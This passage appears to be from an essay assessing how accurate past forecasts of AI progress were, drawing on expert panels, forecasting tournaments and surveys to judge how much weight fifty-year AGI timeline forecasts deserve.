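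The LEAP panel did better on this. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd, who had publicly argued that AGI might arrive by 2030, gave only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

A median date of 2054 is compatible with a solution in 2026. If a researcher gave each year the same chance, about 2.3%, the probability of a solution within 21 months was about 4%. Events that good forecasters give a 4% chance sometimes happen. Several such surprises are harder to excuse, but the olympiad, FrontierMath and the Navier–Stokes proof probably count as one big miss rather than three, because they all involve mathematics.

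Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low test score can rise. An improvement that doubles a score from 2% to 4% would also raise a score of 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 tournament questions that had been settled. The superforecasters were too optimistic about green energy, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The experts' forecast of $3.50 was even further off.

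### The forecasts that were too fast

The people who expected too much from AI were mostly the leaders of AI companies. Todd found that they were only slightly too optimistic, and suggests that when a company leader predicts something within six months, it should be expected in six to eighteen. According to Sarma and colleagues, in early 2026 some of these leaders put AGI one to four years away. Tripling the longest of these forecasts gives 2038, well within fifty years. But Todd's rule is based on forecasts about the next few months, and there is no good reason to think that forecasts of a fully general system are off by the same factor.

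Company leaders know what their unreleased models can do, but they also have an interest in sounding optimistic, because they need investors and staff. That interest is a reason to doubt their forecasts in advance, though their forecasts over this period were no less accurate than other people's.

Todd notes that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, the most aggressive public scenario. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would be earning in September 2026, predicting $38 billion a year when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

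But eighteen months is a short period, and it was an unusually good one for AI. The longer record is more mixed and includes failed predictions about self-driving cars and radiologists. Someone reviewing the forecasts in 2021 might well have concluded that people expect too much of AI.

Todd's review also relies heavily on tests of mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest. Forecasts of slow change were right about AI's wider effects. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large change in economic output or employment by now. Epoch AI's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%.

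### From a two-year forecast to a fifty-year one

The people who did best on short-term questions disagree about the long-term ones. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found the two groups about equally accurate in their forecasts for 2025. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risks.

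People can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree more about how closely the tests resemble the work a general system would have to do than about how fast AI will improve on them. Even an accurate forecast of test scores can't settle that disagreement.

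The forecasts settled so far also cover three years at most. The next batch of tournament questions comes due in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and AI experts a 9% chance, that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. A fifty-year forecast made in 2012, at the start of the deep learning era, can't be scored until 2062.

Short-run errors still matter somewhat to the argument because they show which way to adjust the forecasts. The LEAP experts' median date for AGI, assuming it comes this century, was 2050, 24 years away when they gave it. If they are too pessimistic, as most forecasters have recently been, AGI will come sooner and the argument's conclusion is more likely to hold than their figures imply. If they are too optimistic and the wait is twice as long, AGI will come in 2074, still just within fifty years. An error as large as Simon and Newell's about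 chess, a factor of four, would move the date to 2122.

This makes the fifty-year claim much more secure than a claim about 2030, but it doesn't reduce the 20% chance the median expert gives to AGI not arriving this century. Accurate forecasts of test scores are poor evidence about that 20%, because it presumably covers cases where scores keep rising without leading to a general system, or where war or regulation stops the work.

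### Do experts add anything to the trends?

Sarma and colleagues point out that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours also finds that all five groups it reviewed had shortened their estimates, but it doesn't consider any of them especially reliable.

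The methods are only partly independent. Hadshar summarises the reasons the tournament's teams gave for their forecasts, and many of them rely on the same few trends: growth in computing power, rapid progress in language models, and AI reaching milestones ahead of schedule. The teams also drew on other people's forecasts, citing Metaculus, AI Impacts' surveys and Ajeya Cotra's estimates based on computing power. One team quoted a summary by Holden Karnofsky that included Davidson's forecast from elapsed time. Treating Davidson's forecast, the surveys and the tournament as three separate pieces of evidence therefore means counting some of the same evidence more than once.

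Members of some teams had already argued with each other about what the history of AI implies. One team explained that its members disagreed mainly because some were projecting from the past year or two, while others considered that people had worked on AI for about 75 years and had often been too optimistic. Their probabilities therefore cannot serve as independent evidence for either side, because both sides had already used the history to reach them.

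The tournament also compared forecasts with a simple formula that extended the current trend in a straight line. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat the formula. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the formula either. The formula had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly, but expert opinion still apparently added little to a simple projection of the trend.

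Experts can't forecast advanced AI just by extending a trend line, because nobody has a scale that runs all the way to AI that can do every office job. They have to judge how the trends they can measure relate to that goal. This judgement is the part of their forecasts that could add new information, but it is also the part on which they agree least. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty.

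Someone who has already raised their estimate because of METR's time horizons and the proofs of 2026 should raise it only slightly more on hearing that experts have also become more optimistic, because the experts have seen much of the same evidence. Someone who has not followed AI can reasonably give the experts' figures more weight, as a summary of how the trends look to people who have.
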